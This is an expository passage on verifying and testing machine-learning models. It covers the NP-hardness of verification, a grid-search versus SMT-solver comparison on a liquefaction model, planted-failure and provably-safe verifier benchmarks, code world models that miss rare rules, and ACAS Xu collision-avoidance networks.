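A larger model can slow a solver down, even though a narrower failure region need not. The queries in this section are *NP-complete* for both tree ensembles and ReLU networks. A computer can therefore check a proposed counterexample quickly, but a fast method for deciding whether one exists would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems that nobody knows how to solve efficiently. All known complete solvers take exponential time on some models.

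The proofs show how to encode a hard logic puzzle, called *3-SAT*, as a model. The puzzle has a set of variables that can each be true or false, and a list of clauses such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". The task is to decide whether some choice of values makes every clause true.

Kantchelian and colleagues turn such a puzzle into a tree ensemble with one feature for each variable and one tree for each clause. A feature above 0.5 stands for "true". Each tree outputs 1 if its clause is true and minus the total number of clauses if it is false. With 13 clauses, the model's output is 13 if they are all true and at most 12 − 13 = −1 if any is false. The model therefore has a positive output for some input exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so a fast solver for tree ensembles would also solve 3-SAT quickly.

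Katz and colleagues published a similar proof for ReLU networks, but Sälzer and Lange later found errors in it. The proof relies on a network that forces its inputs to be close to 0 or 1, so that they can represent "false" and "true", but the units meant to do this accept every value in between. The proof also did not show that a counterexample can always be written with a reasonable number of digits, which is necessary for checking it quickly. Sälzer and Lange fixed both problems, so its conclusion still holds.

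They also showed that one hidden layer is enough. For a puzzle with n variables, their network has inputs x₁, …, xₙ between 0 and 1 and the output

y = Σᵢ |xᵢ − ½| − Σⱼ ReLU(1 − cⱼ).

Two ReLU units can compute each term |xᵢ − ½|. The number cⱼ is the sum of the three parts of clause j. A part such as "A is true" contributes the input for A, and "B is false" contributes 1 minus the input for B. The first sum reaches its maximum of n/2 only when every input is 0 or 1. At those inputs, the second sum is zero only if every clause has at least one true part. So y equals n/2 exactly when the inputs solve the puzzle, and is smaller everywhere else.

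If the specification requires y to be below n/2, the only possible failures are at the corners of the input domain. A grid with just the values 0 and 1 for each feature would test every corner, so passing every test would prove that the specification holds. But the grid has 2^n points, or about 10^15 for 50 variables. Uniform random draws would have no chance of finding a failure, because the corners have no volume. A solver may do much better than the grid on many of these puzzles, but no known solver does so on all of them.

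Sälzer and Lange prove that the problem remains NP-hard (at least as hard as any NP-complete problem) even if each weight and constant in the network can only be zero, one fixed positive number or one fixed negative number.

These results apply to the worst case, and trained models can be much easier to check. Kantchelian and colleagues report acceptable running times for all the common tree ensembles they tried. But each additional ReLU unit can double the number of cases. If a solver had to check every case and took one second for a given network, adding 30 units would increase the time to about 34 years. The certificate can grow just as fast, since it may have to include a proof for every case the solver ruled out.

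## A direct comparison: 1.6 billion grid points and one solver query

Kumar searched one model, trained on real data, with uniform grids and then used an SMT solver on the same question. The largest grid search checked 1.6 billion points and found no failure, while the solver found one in 0.19 seconds. This clearly shows that a grid can miss a failure region. It is weaker evidence against testing in general, because several tests that need less computation would probably have found the same failure.

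### The model and the distance specification

The data come from 7,291 sites in Christchurch, New Zealand, after the 2011 earthquake. The ground slid sideways by at least 0.3 metres at 3,055 sites and moved less at the other 4,236 (Hsiao, Kumar and Rathje, 2026, *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions*). *Explainable AI models for predicting liquefaction-induced lateral spreading* (Hsiao, Kumar and Rathje, 2024) explains that movements below 0.3 metres are statistically indistinguishable from none.

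Kumar's models use four features of each site: groundwater depth, distance to the nearest free face, slope and peak ground acceleration. He trained the main one with XGBoost, a program that builds decision trees one after another so that each new tree corrects errors left by earlier ones. The model has 100 trees, each at most five comparisons deep. Kumar trained it on 5,832 sites and tested it on the other 1,459, where it was right 82.5% of the time. A model that always predicted "no sliding" would be right about 58% of the time.

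The comparison with grids concerns sites far from a free face where the shaking was weak. Writing ℓ for the distance in kilometres, p for the acceleration as a fraction of gravity (g) and f for the model's output, the *distance specification* is

ℓ > 2.5 and p < 0.35 ⇒ f ≤ 0.

An output above zero means the model gives sliding a probability of more than 50%. Kumar chose 2.5 km because it exceeds the greatest documented extent of sliding in Christchurch, and 0.35 g because the weakest shaking at any confirmed sliding site was 0.37 g. A second, narrower specification adds the condition that the slope is below 0.1%, which is practically flat.

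Only four training sites meet the condition of the distance specification, and none of them slid, so training did little to control the model's output there. The 2026 paper by Hsiao, Kumar and Rathje describes a similar effect elsewhere in the data. Only 21 of their training sites had groundwater shallower than 0.7 metres, and two of those slid. Their trained model predicts lower risk where groundwater is very shallow, which contradicts the physics.

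### Five grids and two queries

Kumar ran five grids over the whole domain, with the same number of values for every feature. None of them found a failure of either specification.

| Values per feature | Points in the grid | Points in the premise region | Time | First distance beyond 2.5 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 810,000 | 18,900 | under 0.1 s | 2.609 km |
| 50 | 6.25 million | 150,000 | 0.1 s | 2.551 km |
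| 100 | 100 million | 2.16 million | 1.7 s | 2.526 km |
| 150 | 506 million | 10.5 million | 17 s | 2.517 km |
| 200 | 1.6 billion | 32.6 million | 184 s | 2.513 km |

The last column, which is not in Kumar's paper, follows from his range of distances, 0 to 3.29 km, if each grid includes both ends of the range. Such grids reproduce his counts of premise points exactly.

The solver returned a counterexample to the distance specification in 0.19 seconds and one to the flat-ground specification in 0.7 seconds. The first counterexample is a site with groundwater at 1.73 metres, a distance of 2.501 km, a slope of 0.05% and an acceleration of 0.33 g. The model's output for this site is 0.169, which corresponds to a 54% probability of sliding. Kumar ran the XGBoost model itself on this input and got the same output, so the failure is not an error in the solver's formula.

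He reports that the failure region covers distances from 2.500 to 2.505 km and slopes below 0.05%, so it spans five metres of distance and about half a percent of the slope range. He does not report its extent in groundwater depth or acceleration.

### Why every grid missed

The region begins where the specification starts to apply and ends five metres later, presumably at one of the model's thresholds. On the largest grid, neighbouring distances are 16.5 metres apart. One is at 2.496 km, where the specification does not yet apply, and the next is at 2.513 km, eight metres beyond the region. On the coarser grids, the first distance after the region is even farther beyond it. Every grid includes a slope of zero, which is inside the region's range, so slope did not cause the misses.

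Only 32.6 million of the 1.6 billion grid points (2%) meet the specification's condition, so the rest could not be failures. Of those 32.6 million, only the 163,200 with a slope of zero fall within the failure region's range of slopes, and all of them are too far from the free face to be in the region.

The misses also depended on Kumar's choice of round numbers for the grid sizes. The following calculations are not his, but they use his published ranges. A grid with 101 values per feature instead of 100 includes a distance of 2.5004 km, which is inside the failure region. Grids with 26, 51, 151 and 201 values also include it, because 2.5004 km is exactly 19/25 of the 3.29 km maximum. All five grids contain the same test point: groundwater at 1.733 metres, a distance of 2.5004 km, a slope of zero and an acceleration of 0.33 g. This point differs from the solver's counterexample by less than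 a centimetre in groundwater depth and about a metre in distance, so the model probably fails there too. Kumar has published the code and the trained models, so anyone can check.

The grid with 26 values per feature has 456,976 points. Kumar's grid of 810,000 points took less than 0.1 seconds, so the smaller grid would probably have found the failure sooner than the solver did. But a tester would have had no reason to prefer 26 values to 30, or 201 to 200. If the largest grid had started at a random offset along the distance axis, it would have had about a 30% chance of placing a plane in the region.

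A grid needs 659 distance values to guarantee that at least one falls inside a region five metres wide. Using 659 values for every feature gives 1.9 × 10^11 points, which would take about six hours at the largest grid's rate of 8.7 million points per second. Even this grid guarantees a hit only if the region is wide enough in depth and acceleration. A tester who knew that the region was narrow in distance could combine 659 distances with 50 values of each other feature. That would take 82 million points, fewer than Kumar's middle grid, but nothing in the results of the first five grids indicates that distance is the feature to refine.

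### Cheaper tests that Kumar did not run

The specification's distance limit is a better place to look. A tester who knows only that the specification starts to apply at 2.5 km can add a distance just beyond that limit, such as 2.501 km. Software testers routinely check values on either side of a limit. Combining this distance with the largest grid's values for the other features, and keeping only accelerations below 0.35 g, gives 200 × 200 × 17 = 680,000 tests. These include slopes of zero and depths 2.9 cm apart, so they would hit the failure region if it spans at least 2.9 cm of depth at one of the tested accelerations.

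Confining the grid to the premise region would also have helped. The distances would then run only from 2.5 to 3.29 km, so 200 values would be about four metres apart, and at least one would have to fall inside the failure region. Kumar's largest budget would have been enough for such a grid.

Random sampling would also have had a good chance of finding the region, even over the whole domain. The region covers 0.15% of the distance range and 0.48% of the slope range, which multiply to about 7.2 millionths. Its share of the domain is that product times its share of the area formed by depth and acceleration. By the rule of three, 1.6 billion random draws have at least a 95% chance of hitting the region if it fills at least about 0.026% of that area. If the region spans all the accelerations that the specification allows, from 0.33 to 0.35 g, a depth range of 1.8 cm is enough.

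Kumar's results do not establish whether the region is that large. The solver's two counterexamples have the same output and lie at depths of 1.73 and 1.72 metres, which suggests that the region spans at least about a centimetre in depth. Sampling only from the premise region would need 32 million draws, 2% as many, for the same chance of a hit. At the largest grid's evaluation rate, those draws would take about four seconds.

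Finding violations of Kumar's rule that stronger shaking must never lower the predicted risk took only a small sample and no solver. He checked the rule on 120 profiles, each varying the acceleration while holding the other features fixed. Every unconstrained XGBoost model he trained violated it on all 120.

Testing could even have provided a proof for this model, because it has only four features. Each of its 100 trees has one fewer comparison than leaves, so 2,380 leaves imply 2,280 comparisons. The thresholds in those comparisons divide the domain into at most about 1.1 × 10^11 cells, however they are distributed among the features. Testing one point per cell, on a grid aligned to the thresholds, would settle the specification in about three and a half hours.

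Kumar's comparison therefore supports his conclusion that grid testing can detect violations but cannot certify that there are none. However, he ran no random sampling, boundary tests or directed search on this specification, so the comparison provides no evidence that they would have missed the failure.

### Repaired models and their proofs

Kumar also used the solver to help repair models. He trained a model, checked it against all four specifications, used the counterexamples to choose a correction, then retrained the model and checked it again. His main correction was a *monotone constraint*, a training option that forces the output to move in only one direction as a feature increases.

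He applied this to XGBoost and to the *explainable boosting machine* (EBM), which adds up a step-shaped curve for each feature and a step-shaped surface for each of several pairs of features. The table gives the results for the five models he checked formally.

| Model | Deep groundwater | Stronger shaking | Distance | Flat ground | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, unconstrained | fails | fails | fails | fails | 82.5% |
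| XGBoost, constrained on three features | fails | proved | fails | fails | 69.3% |
| EBM, unconstrained | fails | fails | fails | fails | 80.1% |
| EBM, constrained on acceleration | fails | proved | fails | fails | 70.5% |
| EBM, constrained on all four features | fails | proved | proved | proved | 67.2% |

Monotone constraints fix the direction in which the output moves but not its level. In the constrained XGBoost model, deeper groundwater can never raise the predicted risk. The model still predicts sliding for a site with groundwater 5.014 metres deep and a free face 11 metres away, because the short distance outweighs the deep groundwater. Without the second check, a developer might have assumed the constraints had solved the problem.

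The last model in the table has a certificate for the distance specification. It still narrowly violates the groundwater specification, as the solver found an input at a depth of 5.003 metres with a predicted probability of 50.3%. The constraints also made the model 12.9 percentage points less accurate than the unconstrained EBM, and it is only about nine points more accurate than always predicting "no sliding". None of the 33 models Kumar trained combined an accuracy above 80% with full compliance.

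Certifying the distance specification may not have required a solver. If the constraints hold exactly for all four features, one passing check at the riskiest corner of the premise region would prove the specification. That corner has the shallowest groundwater, the steepest slope, a distance just beyond 2.5 km and an acceleration just below 0.35 g. The solver doesn't need these constraints, so it can also prove the specification for an unconstrained model, if that model has no failures.

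### Queries that took minutes

The 0.19-second result came from a favourable case. For the unconstrained EBM, checking the same distance specification took 1,331 seconds, or about 22 minutes, and required a solver specialised in linear arithmetic. The EBM's formula has roughly 26,000 if-then-else terms, more than ten times as many as the XGBoost model's. The solver found a counterexample at 2.52 km, where the EBM predicted a probability of 53%.

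A grid search might have been faster on this model. The solver's counterexample to the flat-ground specification is at 2.72 km and also breaks the distance specification, so the EBM fails even well past the first few metres over the limit. Kumar reports no grid search on the EBM, but his largest XGBoost grid took 184 seconds, about a seventh of the solver's time here.

The form of a query can affect solving time as much as the size of the model does. For the constrained XGBoost model, proving the rule on stronger shaking took 480 seconds directly and 0.6 seconds tree by tree.

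Other tree ensembles have proved much harder for Z3, the solver Kumar used. Chandra, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models*, searched 15 models for *glitches*, places where the output drops and recovers, or rises and falls back, as one feature increases slightly. On ten of the models, Z3 answered no queries within the 5,000-second limit. Gurobi, a mixed-integer solver, answered all but 24 of about 1,000 queries on the same ten. These queries are harder than Kumar's because each compares the model's output at three inputs, and many of the models are larger. Still, a timeout in Z3 may be due more to the choice of solver than to the difficulty of the question.

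### How much the failure matters

The grids missed a marginal failure, in which the model gives sliding a 54% probability, just above the 50% cutoff, in a strip five metres wide on almost flat ground. The failure also depends on a threshold that Kumar set by hand. If the extents he reports are complete, the same model would satisfy the specification with a limit of 2.51 km instead of 2.5 km. He describes his thresholds as bounds for Christchurch that engineers elsewhere would need to recalibrate.

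The model's failures with deep groundwater are more serious. At a depth of 5.65 metres, it predicts sliding with 91% confidence for a site 1.21 km from a free face. It also breaks the groundwater specification at every limit Kumar tried, from 3 to 6 metres. But he did not test this specification with the grids, so it is unclear whether the solver had any advantage over them.

A developer deciding how to handle a failure also needs to know its extent. The box-growing procedure in *Formal Verification of Decision-Tree Ensemble Model and Detection of its Violating-input-value Ranges* could have supplied the missing ranges of depth and acceleration. The developer could then install a filter that sends any input in the box to separate software, though the box may also include inputs that the model handles correctly.

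In *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles*, Naik, Garg and colleagues (2026) instead count failures across the whole domain. They divide it at the model's thresholds and estimate how many of the resulting cells contain inputs whose output changes too much when certain features change. Their program does this for ensembles of up to 100 trees, with a guaranteed limit on the error at a stated confidence. They note that counting solutions is harder in theory than deciding whether one exists, and that counting programs handle much smaller problems in practice. Every cell also counts equally, whether it is five metres or a kilometre wide.

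Kumar's comparison involves one dataset, four features and essentially one failure region, so it cannot show how often grids miss failures in other models. Chandra and colleagues found glitches in almost every tree ensemble they examined, which suggests that narrow irregularities are common in such models. In one classifier, they found 34 glitches by searching around 2,200 test inputs. With features scaled to run from 0 to 1, they went no further than 0.004 from each input, which is less than the 0.005 spacing of a grid with 200 values per feature. They prove that every glitch lies between thresholds in two different trees, much as Kumar's failure region appears to lie between the start of a specification and a threshold in the model. Not every glitch breaks a specification, but three oncologists independently judged one in a breast-cancer model to be a genuine anomaly. The predicted likelihood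 of cancer dropped sharply and then rose again over a tiny range of a feature that measures irregular cell shape.

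## Experiments in which the failures were known or planted

When neither testing nor a solver finds a failure, the model may have none, or both methods may have missed one. A claimed proof does not settle the question if the solver has a bug. Kumar's comparison used the solver to determine whether a model had failures, but that works only for failures a solver can find. Researchers have therefore built models whose failures they know independently, either because a formula gives the right answer or because they planted the failures themselves.

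### Gradient search on two spheres

In *Adversarial Spheres*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) trained networks to tell which of two concentric spheres a point lies on. The spheres are in 500 dimensions and have radii of 1 and 1.3. A point's distance from the centre gives the right answer, so a tester can check the network's answer exactly for any input.

Gilmer and colleagues trained one network, with two hidden layers of 1,000 ReLU units, on 50 million random points. They then tested it on 10 million new random points from each sphere and found no errors. By the rule of three, it misclassifies fewer than about 3 in 10 million points on each sphere, at 95% confidence.

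They also ran a directed search. It started from a random point and repeatedly moved in the direction that most increased the network's score for the wrong sphere, then returned to the sphere it started on. This kept the right answer the same, so any misclassified point was a genuine error, as likely to turn up in a random test as any other single point. The search found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from where it started, while two random points on the inner sphere are typically about 1.41 apart.

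The number of dimensions made a large difference. In two dimensions, a network trained on only 100 points made no visible errors on either circle. The search found no errors in about 60 dimensions or fewer, though some may exist.

### Tiny in volume, yet close to most points

In three dimensions, a region that fills less than a millionth of a sphere cannot lie close to almost every point on it. For example, a round cap that covers one ten-millionth of the sphere is on average about 1.33 radii away from a random point.

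In 500 dimensions, the squares of a point's coordinates add up to 1, so a typical coordinate is only about 1/√500 ≈ 0.045 in size. Only about one random point in ten million has a first coordinate above 0.23, which is more than five times the typical size. These points form a cap as rare as the spot on the ordinary sphere. But an average point has a first coordinate near zero, so it can reach the cap by moving about 0.23 in the right direction.

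Gilmer and colleagues use a known theorem to extend this to error regions of every shape. Among all regions that cover a given share of a sphere, a cap is on average the farthest from a random point. For a fixed share, this maximum average distance shrinks in proportion to 1/√d as the number of dimensions d grows. A cap that starts at 0.46 instead of 0.23 covers only about 10^(−27) of the 500-dimensional sphere, so doubling the distance requires an error rate about 10^20 times lower.

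The theorem depends on the geometry of spheres and need not hold for real data. For images of handwritten digits, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical error region that contains 1% of the images, yet the average distance from an image to the region is 6.59. A network they trained had an error rate of 0.7%, but the average distance from an image to its error region was only 1.3. Its errors were much closer than its error rate required, so a better network could have errors farther away without being more accurate on ordinary test images.

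### Reading the errors from 500 coefficients

A simpler network in the same study allows an exact check. Its hidden units square their inputs instead of applying a ReLU, and its output can be rewritten as

α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² − 1,

where z is the input after a rotation. The network predicts the outer sphere when this is positive.

On the inner sphere the squares add up to 1, so the sum is a weighted average of the coefficients α. It exceeds 1 at some point exactly when at least one coefficient is above 1. On the outer sphere the squares add up to 1.3² = 1.69, so the sum falls below 1 at some point exactly when at least one coefficient is below 1/1.69, or about 0.592. The network is therefore free of errors if and only if all 500 coefficients lie between 0.592 and 1. Checking each coefficient against these bounds gives either a certificate or a counterexample.

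The network passed this check when it was trained on a fresh random sample at every step. When the training set was fixed, most of its coefficients were outside the range, yet it made no errors on 20 million random test points. Gilmer and colleagues give two sets of figures for this result, 394 wrong coefficients with an estimated error rate of 10^(−11) and 325 with 10^(−20). These probably describe different networks, because the caption with the 10^(−11) estimate gives a training set of 100,000 points while the main text gives one million, and more data would explain the lower error rate.

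A hypothetical network shows how so many coefficients can be wrong without affecting random tests. Suppose 250 coefficients are 1.1, which is wrong, and the other 250 are 0.6, which is acceptable. On the inner sphere, the network fails only at points where the first 250 coordinates account for more than 80% of the squared length. At a random point they account for about half, with a standard deviation of three percentage points, so the chance that a random point fails is about 2.5 × 10^(−26).

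Gilmer and colleagues estimated their error rates with a normal approximation and warned that it may be inaccurate for such rare events. For the invented network, the approximation gives an error rate of about 2 × 10^(−16), which is almost ten billion times too high. Their published rates are best read as "far too low to measure by sampling", and the coefficient check does not depend on them.

They also started one network with all its coefficients in the correct range and continued to train it. The average loss (the quantity that training reduces) kept falling, but after 1,000 steps the search could find errors again. Errors on points that almost never appear in training have almost no effect on the average loss, so training does little to prevent them.

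### Failures trained to escape a search

Directed search did well on the spheres because it could follow the network's score towards the errors. For *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) instead trained networks so that this kind of search would miss their failures. They did this to test verifiers, since a verifier must be wrong if it reports a proof where they have planted a counterexample.

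Their 26 networks are small, with between 10 and 75 inputs. Each problem asks whether a network gives the same class to every input in a box around a starting point. For ten boxes per network, Zhou and colleagues picked a random point near a corner of the box and trained the network to misclassify it. The training had two aims:

- At the planted point, the wrong class should score higher than the right one by a margin of 0.01. Beyond that margin, training stops pushing the scores apart, because a larger gap would make the failure easier to find.
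- Everywhere else in the box, the network should be right. In each round of training, a gradient search looks for other failures, and the network trains on the points that the search returns. It also trains on the points from up to 299 earlier rounds, so that correcting one point does not undo the correction of another.

Both details mattered. In a separate trial on four kinds of network, an average of between 5.8 and 10 of the ten failures stayed hidden with the margin rule, and at most 1.2 without it. None stayed hidden when the network trained only on the latest round's points.

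Zhou and colleagues then attacked all 260 planted failures with AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks, and with a gradient search that ran 5,000 steps from each of 1,000 starting points. They dropped the 54 boxes in which these attacks found failures and kept the other 206, so the benchmark is hard for these attacks because of this selection as well as the training. The verifiers' own searches also missed most of the remaining failures.

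The failures are hard to find partly because they are small. In one network with 25 inputs, the planted points were on average 0.00026 from the nearest correctly classified input, measured along the feature that changed most. Each box is one unit wide, so a cube that extends 0.00026 in every direction from a planted point fills about 10^(−82) of the box, and a grid would need about 10^82 points to be sure of hitting that cube. The real failure region may extend farther in some directions.

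### Verifiers that proved something false

Zhou and colleagues ran four verifiers on the 206 problems, with a limit of 100 seconds each. Three of the four reported at least one proof, which had to be false. The table gives counts calculated from the published percentages, with the verifiers' versions and settings listed separately.

| Verifier | False proofs | Networks affected |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, splitting the units | 10 | average pooling |
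| α,β-CROWN, splitting the inputs | 7 | average pooling |
| NeuralSAT, splitting the units | 10 | average pooling |
| NeuralSAT, splitting the inputs | 4 | average pooling |
| Marabou, 2023 version | 29 | tanh units and vision transformers |
| Marabou, 2024 version | 0 | none |
| PyRAT | 0 | none |

The errors of α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT had the same cause. Both compute bounds with a software library called auto_LiRPA, which mishandled average pooling, an operation that replaces small patches of an image with their averages. The library's code was written as if neighbouring patches never overlap, and when they did, it returned wrong bounds without a warning. Its developers have since fixed the error. Comparing the two verifiers would not have exposed it, because both gave the same false answer.

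Marabou's developers suspect a fault in its connection to Gurobi, an outside solver, but have not found the exact cause. Its 2023 version claimed proofs for 19 of the 20 planted failures in vision transformers, which are image classifiers built on the attention mechanism. (The 2024 version and PyRAT cannot process these networks at all.)

The same version had already produced false proofs in the 2023 verification competition, where Marabou reported proofs for 100% of the problems in a vision transformer set. No competitor found a counterexample to any of them, so the usual check against rival tools did not catch the mistake. The result later turned out to be unsound because of problems in how Marabou used an outside solver.

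Passing SoundnessBench does not prove that a verifier is sound, either. Zhou and colleagues deliberately broke α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT by narrowing the input ranges and internal bounds that the two programs used. On four networks, the first false proof appeared only after they narrowed the ranges by 26% to 50%, so a verifier whose ranges were 10% too narrow would have passed even though its proofs would be invalid.

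### Networks built to be safe

*Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues, 2026) used the opposite design. Its collection, VeriStressGT, contains 225 problems in which the network should have no failures in the box, so it tests whether verifiers can find a proof that exists.

One construction uses pairs of ReLU units whose inputs are γ + t and γ − t, where γ is a fixed positive number and t varies with the network's input. These inputs sum to 2γ, so at least one is γ or more. The network takes the larger output from each pair and uses the smallest of these values as the score of the right class. The other classes score 0, so the network is always right by a margin of at least γ. But a verifier that bounds each unit separately may fail to rule out both outputs in a pair being zero at once, and must then split the units to do so.

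Another construction computes the exact distance to the nearest failure and makes the box slightly smaller. Others use convolutional layers that shrink every change to the input, attention layers with a limited response, or polynomial units. Troxell and colleagues gave five verifiers ten minutes per problem and counted the correct proofs:

| Construction | Problems | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT | PyRAT | Marabou | nnenum |
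|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layers that shrink changes | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Paired ReLU units | 14 | 13 | 6 | 14 | 2 | 0 |
| Box just short of a failure | 31 | 19 | 27 | 19 | 19 | 24 |
| Attention layers | 35 | 35 | 35 | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| Polynomial units | 22 | 16 | 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All nine constructions | 225 | 193 | 188 | 160 | 122 | 105 |

Many of the zeros occurred because a verifier could not process that type of network, so the totals measure compatibility as well as proving power. Timeouts account for most of the remaining shortfall, but several verifiers also reported failures that do not exist, mostly because of limited numerical precision.

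A proof is harder when the nearest failure is close to the box. In a separate trial, Troxell and colleagues generated polynomial networks with 100 inputs and placed each box at a chosen distance from a point where the network's decision changes. At a distance of 0.005, α,β-CROWN proved all five cases within five minutes. At 0.001 it proved four, and at 0.0001 only one. A solver can cope with a very narrow failure region and still struggle to prove that a box contains no failures when one lies just outside it.

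The correct answers are more certain for some constructions than for others. For the paired units, a few lines of algebra prove that the network is safe. For the polynomial networks, Troxell and colleagues ran a gradient-based search from 50 random starting points in each box and kept the box if the search found no change of class. Much more extensive searches of a similar kind missed the failures in SoundnessBench, so the 22 labels for the polynomial networks are well supported but unproved.

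Troxell and colleagues also made some boxes slightly too large, so that each contained a failure. This exposed a bug in a widely used verifier, which they do not name. The verifier returned false proofs for some specifications that a model can violate in more than one way. Its developers have fixed the bug.

### Programs that match every sample and lack a rule

The missing piece can also be an entire rule. A *code world model* is a program, written by a language model, that predicts what each action will do in a game or physical system. A planner uses the program to simulate possible moves and choose between them. Developers typically accept the program if it reproduces every step in a sample of random play.

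*When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) added a tiebreak rule to a small board game. The rule decides about 2.5% of games between random players but roughly half of those between competent planners. A program without the rule matched every step in a random sample that happened not to include the rule, and it was right about at least 98% of the positions the planner examined. Over 4,800 games against an opponent with the correct rules, a planner using this program scored 40.4%, compared with 49.5% for a planner using the correct program.

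Aguilar Martín estimates the expected loss by multiplying the chance that N random games all miss the rule, (1 − r)^N, by the loss from playing without it, here 9.1 percentage points, where r is the share of random games that trigger the rule. With r = 2.5%, a sample of 20 games misses the rule 60% of the time, so the expected loss is 5.5 points. A sample of 100 games misses it 8% of the time, which reduces the expected loss to 0.7 points. The multiplication is valid only if the loss caused by a faulty program is unrelated to its chance of passing the check.

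The probability is exact for independent games, so experiments can only test whether the rest of the process behaves as the formula assumes. In the board game, the language model's incomplete program passed only when the sample did not include the tiebreak. In several small games with complete rules, every program that passed the random check was also correct on the positions the planner visited.

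Aguilar Martín (2026), in *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule*, repeated the test with simulated physical systems. In one, a cart moves along a line with a small reward on the left and a larger one on the right, behind a wall. Moving the wall farther from the start reduced the share of random runs that touch it from 32% to 0.24%, and the check missed the wall at the predicted rate. A sample of 100 runs misses the farthest wall about 79% of the time. If a share r of runs touch the wall, a sample of N runs misses it with probability (1 − r)^N. Testing the finished program on M further runs lowers the chance that both samples miss it to (1 − r)^(N + M).

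When the wall was absent from the sample, the language models always wrote a program without it, and the program passed. When the sample included the wall, models from the GPT-5 family wrote the exact rule in 105 of 111 attempts. But when the missing rule applied inside a two-dimensional region, such as a disc, none of 156 attempts recovered it, even though every sample contained examples of it. A sample that hits a failure region gives a developer a counterexample, but the repair may still be wrong.

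### Why optimisers and adversaries reach rare regions

The cart's planner simulates many sequences of actions and follows the one with the highest predicted reward. When the program omitted the wall, it predicted that driving right would lead to the larger reward. The planner therefore drove right and stayed stuck against the wall in every episode, wherever the wall was. It lost nearly all the reward it could have earned. With the correct program, it went left and collected the smaller reward.

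A planner is likely to find a rare error if the error makes a plan look better than it is. Suppose one in a thousand random plans has a falsely high predicted reward, higher than the prediction for any other plan. A tester who tries 100 random plans has a 90% chance of seeing none of these. A planner that compares 1,000 random plans has a 63% chance of including at least one, in which case it will choose one. Over ten such decisions, it is almost certain to act on the error at least once. If the error instead makes plans look worse than they are, the planner avoids them and loses only the reward they would have produced.

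This weakens the rule of three, whose limit rises to 3c/N when inputs can be up to c times as likely in use as in the test. The tiebreak decided about 20 times as many competent games as random ones, so c was at least 20. The cart hit the farthest wall in every episode but in only 0.24% of random runs, so c was more than 400. Assuming a Lipschitz constant, Aguilar Martín also calculated the part of the state space where the cart's random check was guaranteed to detect an error as large as the missing wall. Only about 2% of the stuck planner's queries fell there.

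On the 500-dimensional sphere, a step of length 0.23 in a random direction typically changes the first coordinate by only about 0.01, so random noise almost never carries a point into the cap. An attacker can reach the cap with one step of the same length by moving straight towards it. An upper limit on the volume of the failure region is therefore a poor measure of the risk to a model that faces attackers.

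Tests that follow the optimiser can be far more effective than random ones. Aguilar Martín wrote another game, Beacon, in which players must work out hidden information from what they observe, and gave the planner a program that does this wrongly. The program made no mistakes in 8,156 comparisons across 2,000 random games, but the planner that used it lost every game it played. A planner with the correct program won half. Replacing one of the 2,000 random games with a game played by a trusted planner exposed four mistakes. A directed search for contradictions rejected the program after examining 17 positions.

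The trusted planner needed the correct rules, which a developer may not have in a form that a program can run, and the directed search can take exponential time in larger games. Aguilar Martín designed these games and physical systems so that good play would lead to the missing rule. The experiments show that a planner can turn a rare error into a constant one, but not how often this happens in programs that people use.

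## Evidence from aircraft and robot controllers

Aircraft and robot controllers have become main test cases for verifiers because many have only a few inputs, such as distances and speeds, and use networks small enough for a solver to handle. Engineers have also usually written a specification of what the system must never do, which testers can use.

### Five inputs and a turn advisory

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system that advises an unmanned aircraft how to turn when another aircraft comes near. Its designers first stored the advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about memory on certified aircraft hardware. Katz and colleagues describe an array of 45 neural networks that can replace the table and needs less than 3 megabytes.

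Each network has five inputs: the distance and direction to the intruder, the intruder's heading relative to the aircraft's own, and the speeds of the two aircraft. The previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation determine which of the 45 networks runs. The network scores five advisories, and the system chooses the one with the lowest score. The advisories are a weak or strong turn to either side and "clear of conflict", which means no turn is needed.

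Five inputs are few enough for a coarse grid. With 100 values per input, the grid has 10 billion points, which take just under three hours per network to check at a million runs per second. But the grid's distance values would be about 610 feet apart, which is wider than the 500 feet within which two aircraft at the same altitude count as nearly colliding.

Katz and colleagues wrote ten specifications, which they call properties, for the networks. Property 3, for example, is that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when the intruder is straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft.

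### From days to seconds

In 2017, Katz and colleagues checked these properties with their solver, Reluplex. The times below cover only the queries that it answered.

| Property | Proved | Refuted | Timed out | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: a distant, much slower intruder keeps the "clear of conflict" score below a fixed limit | 41 networks | 0 | 4 | 110 hours |
| 2: in similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 1 | 35 | 0 | 23 hours |
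| 3 and 4: no "clear of conflict" when the intruder is straight ahead | 84 results | 0 | 0 | 11 hours |
| 5 to 10: consistent advice in a particular region, one network each | 4 | 1 | 1 | 100 hours |

The 35 violations of property 2 were acceptable, because the networks are strongly biased toward repeating their previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away. The violation in the last row was a real error, where a network's output did not match the original table. Simulations had already revealed this discrepancy, so the solver confirmed a known fault. The solver's proofs were the larger advance, because the 1.5 million simulated encounters in earlier certification work could not have proved that the properties hold.

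The size of the region strongly affected the running time. In a separate test, Katz and colleagues checked whether one network gave the same advisory throughout a box around a chosen input. The proof took 6 seconds when the box extended 0.01 in each direction and about 4 hours when it extended 0.1.

Current verifiers are much faster than Reluplex. In the results Kaulen and colleagues report for about a dozen ACAS Xu problems in the 2025 competition, the fastest tool finished in one to three seconds and the slowest took up to 96. The 2026 rules limit the total time allowed for any set of problems to six hours (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*), whereas Reluplex needed about ten days for the answers in the table. Part of the gain comes from hardware, because most current tools run on graphics processors.

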